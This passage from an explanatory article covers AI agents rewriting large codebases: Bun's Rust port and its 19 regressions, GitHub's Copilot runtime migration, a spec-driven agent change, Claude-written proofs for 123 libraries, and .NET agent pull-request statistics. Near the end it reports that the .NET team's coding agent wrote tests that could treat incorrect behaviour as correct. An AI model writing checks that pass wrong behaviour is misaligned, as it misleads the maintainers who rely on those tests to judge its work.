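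The tests were the most important gate. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on the old program and the new one. On Linux they make about 1.4 million checks. On the forum Hacker News, Sumner denied that the port had weakened them. It changed 28 test files, mostly by adding tests, and removed no existing test or check. One group of tests, which expects an error on deeply nested files, became harder. The Rust version needs less memory for such files, so 25,000 levels no longer triggered the error, and Sumner's team raised the depth to 200,000.

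Sumner read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, but relied on the tests and the AI reviewers for the rest. At Anthropic's public prices, the model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000. That figure excludes Sumner's time and the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of AI security review.

### What got past the checks

Sumner also published the faults that the port introduced. By July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four, and the last column of the table suggests a check that would probably have caught each one:

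| What went wrong | Cause | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Live page updates broke in some React projects | Rust left a necessary step out of release builds | A test of that feature on a release build |
| Large projects crashed | A temporary value cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272 | A search for leftover placeholders, or a test with a huge project |
| Reading certain text data crashed the program | The Zig code ignored a stray last byte, and the Rust function didn't | A test with an odd number of bytes |
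| An update command printed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" | Rust handled colour codes after inserting the package name, not before | A test that compares the printed text |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In the first case, both versions amounted to "assert that adding this file to the list worked", so a reviewer comparing the two lines would have seen a faithful translation. Zig runs the assertion in every build, so it always adds the file. Rust removes this kind of assertion from release builds, including the step that adds the file. Debug builds, which developers use for testing, worked normally.

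The filename limit is harder to excuse. A comment next to the value described it as a placeholder, but two AI reviewers and all the tests failed to catch it.

Rust's memory-safety guarantees don't cover blocks marked "unsafe", which Bun needs for its C and C++ libraries. In July, these blocks held about 4% of Bun's Rust code. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports forbidden memory operations, can find some of the memory faults in them, but nobody seems to have run it before the merge. According to the personal blog wiggels-dev (2026), someone reported the day after the merge that the code failed even basic Miri checks. Sumner's team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code.

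Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. The new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release and introduced 19 new ones. But the 128 probably include bugs the team found with better tools after the port, and both counts cover only bugs found in about two months.

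### Replacing GitHub's Copilot runtime piece by piece

GitHub took a slower route when it moved its Copilot runtime, which handles the agents' sessions, tools and calls to AI models, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner Microsoft, led the work and describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the move produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks.

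Toub replaced one component at a time while the rest of the team kept adding features. The new code went in through 128 pull requests, and the existing end-to-end tests ran against it throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). Fifteen agents worked on the part that coordinates sessions, each in a separate copy of the code. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the project (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*).

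This gave GitHub a check that Bun's port lacked. If a release with one new component fails, the fault is probably in that component. Bun's agents replaced everything at once, which Sumner preferred because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists human review among the safeguards, but Jovanović points out that no person read all the new code. The 128 pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines each of the final program, around 120 times the median human pull request in Kraishan's data. Toub said the rewrite cost about $120,000 in model use and took three weeks of his time, which is too short for anyone to read 800,000 lines carefully.

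GitHub, which sells Copilot, credited the port to "just one engineer and a team of agents" and said it had retained code quality. Teammates also reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. The new runtime ran at least three times as fast in the headline benchmarks, but speed is not evidence of code quality. Engineer's Codex argues that an existing program is a good specification for agents, but that they miss its hidden behaviour. Several of Bun's regressions involved hidden behaviour that the agents had missed.

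A smaller port was checked more strictly. In a February 2026 account that Willison quotes, a developer used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of a JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and the developer reported no regressions. With this method, any input can serve as a test, even if nobody knows the correct output in advance. The developer also chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

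### An architectural change that nobody read

An old version of a program can't be used to check behaviour that it never had. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) gives the full account of the 189-file change that Abdo and Brom summarise. The program is a coding agent that runs inside VS Code. Its old code assumed that the panel showing the AI's answer stayed open until the answer was finished, and closing the panel stopped the request. In the new version, the answer had to continue in the background, and the panel, when reopened, had to show everything so far and carry on without losing or repeating any text.

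The 717,725-line program had many unit tests. These still passed after the change, but none of them tested the new behaviour, so Abenhaïm used the specification as the standard for correctness. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, corrected about 85 faults in the specification before it wrote the code, and 116 in the code afterwards. The change took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. Abenhaïm skimmed the specification and inspected none of the code.

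Abenhaïm stopped after two checks in a row had found nothing. Earlier counts had varied, with 2 faults found in the fifth check of the code, 13 in the eighth, and 10 in the fifteenth, just before the two clean checks. A clean check is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain. If, for illustration, each check had an even chance of finding a particular fault, two checks would both miss it a quarter of the time. A fault that the model can't recognise would survive any number of checks.

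Abenhaïm then saw no bugs in about thirty sessions of use. A bug that appears in one session out of ten has a 4% chance of not appearing in thirty sessions (0.9^30), and a bug that appears in one out of a hundred has a 74% chance (0.99^30). Much of the difficulty here came from race conditions, which are often rare because they occur only when two events happen in an unlucky order.

Anyone can download the program and try the feature, and Abenhaïm published the session logs. But the source code is not public, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent that did the work. That agent follows about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, accumulated from its earlier failures, so another team that copied only the rounds of specification and checking might not get the same result.

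### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification removes the need to choose which inputs to test. Someone writes a mathematical proof that the code always has a certain property, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The online shop's function `may_proceed`, which adds up a customer's recent requests, is simple enough to show the idea. Take the property "customers who aren't staff get through only if their total is below sixty". The function lets a request through in two places:

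- One comes right after the check for staff, so only staff get through there.
- The other comes after the line that refuses totals of sixty or more, so the total must be below sixty.

There is no other way through, so the property holds for every customer and every possible set of counts.

The proof doesn't show that sixty is the right limit, and it doesn't cover requests that arrive together. If a customer has made 59 requests and sends two more at the same moment, both may be checked against a total of 59 and get through, which makes 61. A proof covers only the property someone wrote down, under the assumptions they made.

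Proofs about real programs can be much longer than the programs themselves. The usual example is seL4, an operating system kernel (core), whose 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler (Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*, 2025).

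Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit writing proofs because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the agent can try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof that passes the checker than code written by hand.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V processors. Claude proved that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run a single thread (do one thing at a time).

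Comparing the 123 libraries with the 20 person-years spent on one kernel isn't a fair measure of the saving, because the two sets of proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says. A program without memory errors can still give wrong answers, as the rate limiter would if someone typed 600 instead of 60. The RISC-V result also doesn't cover larger inputs or conflicts between parts of a program running at the same time, and real software may use the library in ways that the test programs don't. A fair comparison would use the human effort needed to prove the same limited properties by hand.

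Anthropic sells Claude, but these results require less trust in the company than the other reports do, because a proof checker can confirm a proof no matter who wrote it. People still have to read what each proof establishes and decide whether that is enough.

### New software and failed attempts

*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), by the Microsoft engineer Bas Brekelmans, describes how a small team at Microsoft started from an empty repository and built Copilot Cowork, which carries out multi-step office tasks. The team began in January 2026 and released the product worldwide about four and a half months later. Agents wrote most of the code, while engineers wrote the specifications and set the limits on architecture and security. Automatic checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and people concentrated on the riskier changes and on cases where the reviewers disagreed.

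On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the part of Cowork that runs on Microsoft's servers. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes in an eight-hour day, so they can't have reviewed most of them closely. The number of merged pull requests doesn't measure how good the changes were.

Cowork is better evidence than the ports that agents can build a new system under a disciplined process. The Bun port kept a structure that people had designed over five years. Sumner reports that the new code feels very similar to the old, which is reassuring for Bun's maintainers but is little evidence of whether agents design maintainable software. Cowork had no existing design to keep, but its code is less than a year old, so there has been little time to see how maintainable it is.

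A single success shows that something can be done, but not how often attempts succeed, and most published accounts describe successes. Engineer's Codex lists five recent rewrites at large companies and links to the company's own announcement for four of them.

The Microsoft team that maintains the .NET runtime, which runs programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform, did count its failures. Microsoft calls the runtime one of the most complex and scrutinised open-source codebases. Over ten months from May 2025, GitHub's coding agent opened 878 pull requests there, and the team merged 535 of them (61%). A summary on daily.dev gives the success rate as 67.9%, probably because it leaves out requests that were still open.

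The agent succeeded most often at cleaning up and removing code (84.7%) and least often at improving performance (54.5%). Its success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave it proper setup instructions, but the models probably also improved over those months. The team found that the agent struggled with architectural judgement and that its tests could treat incorrect behaviour as correct.
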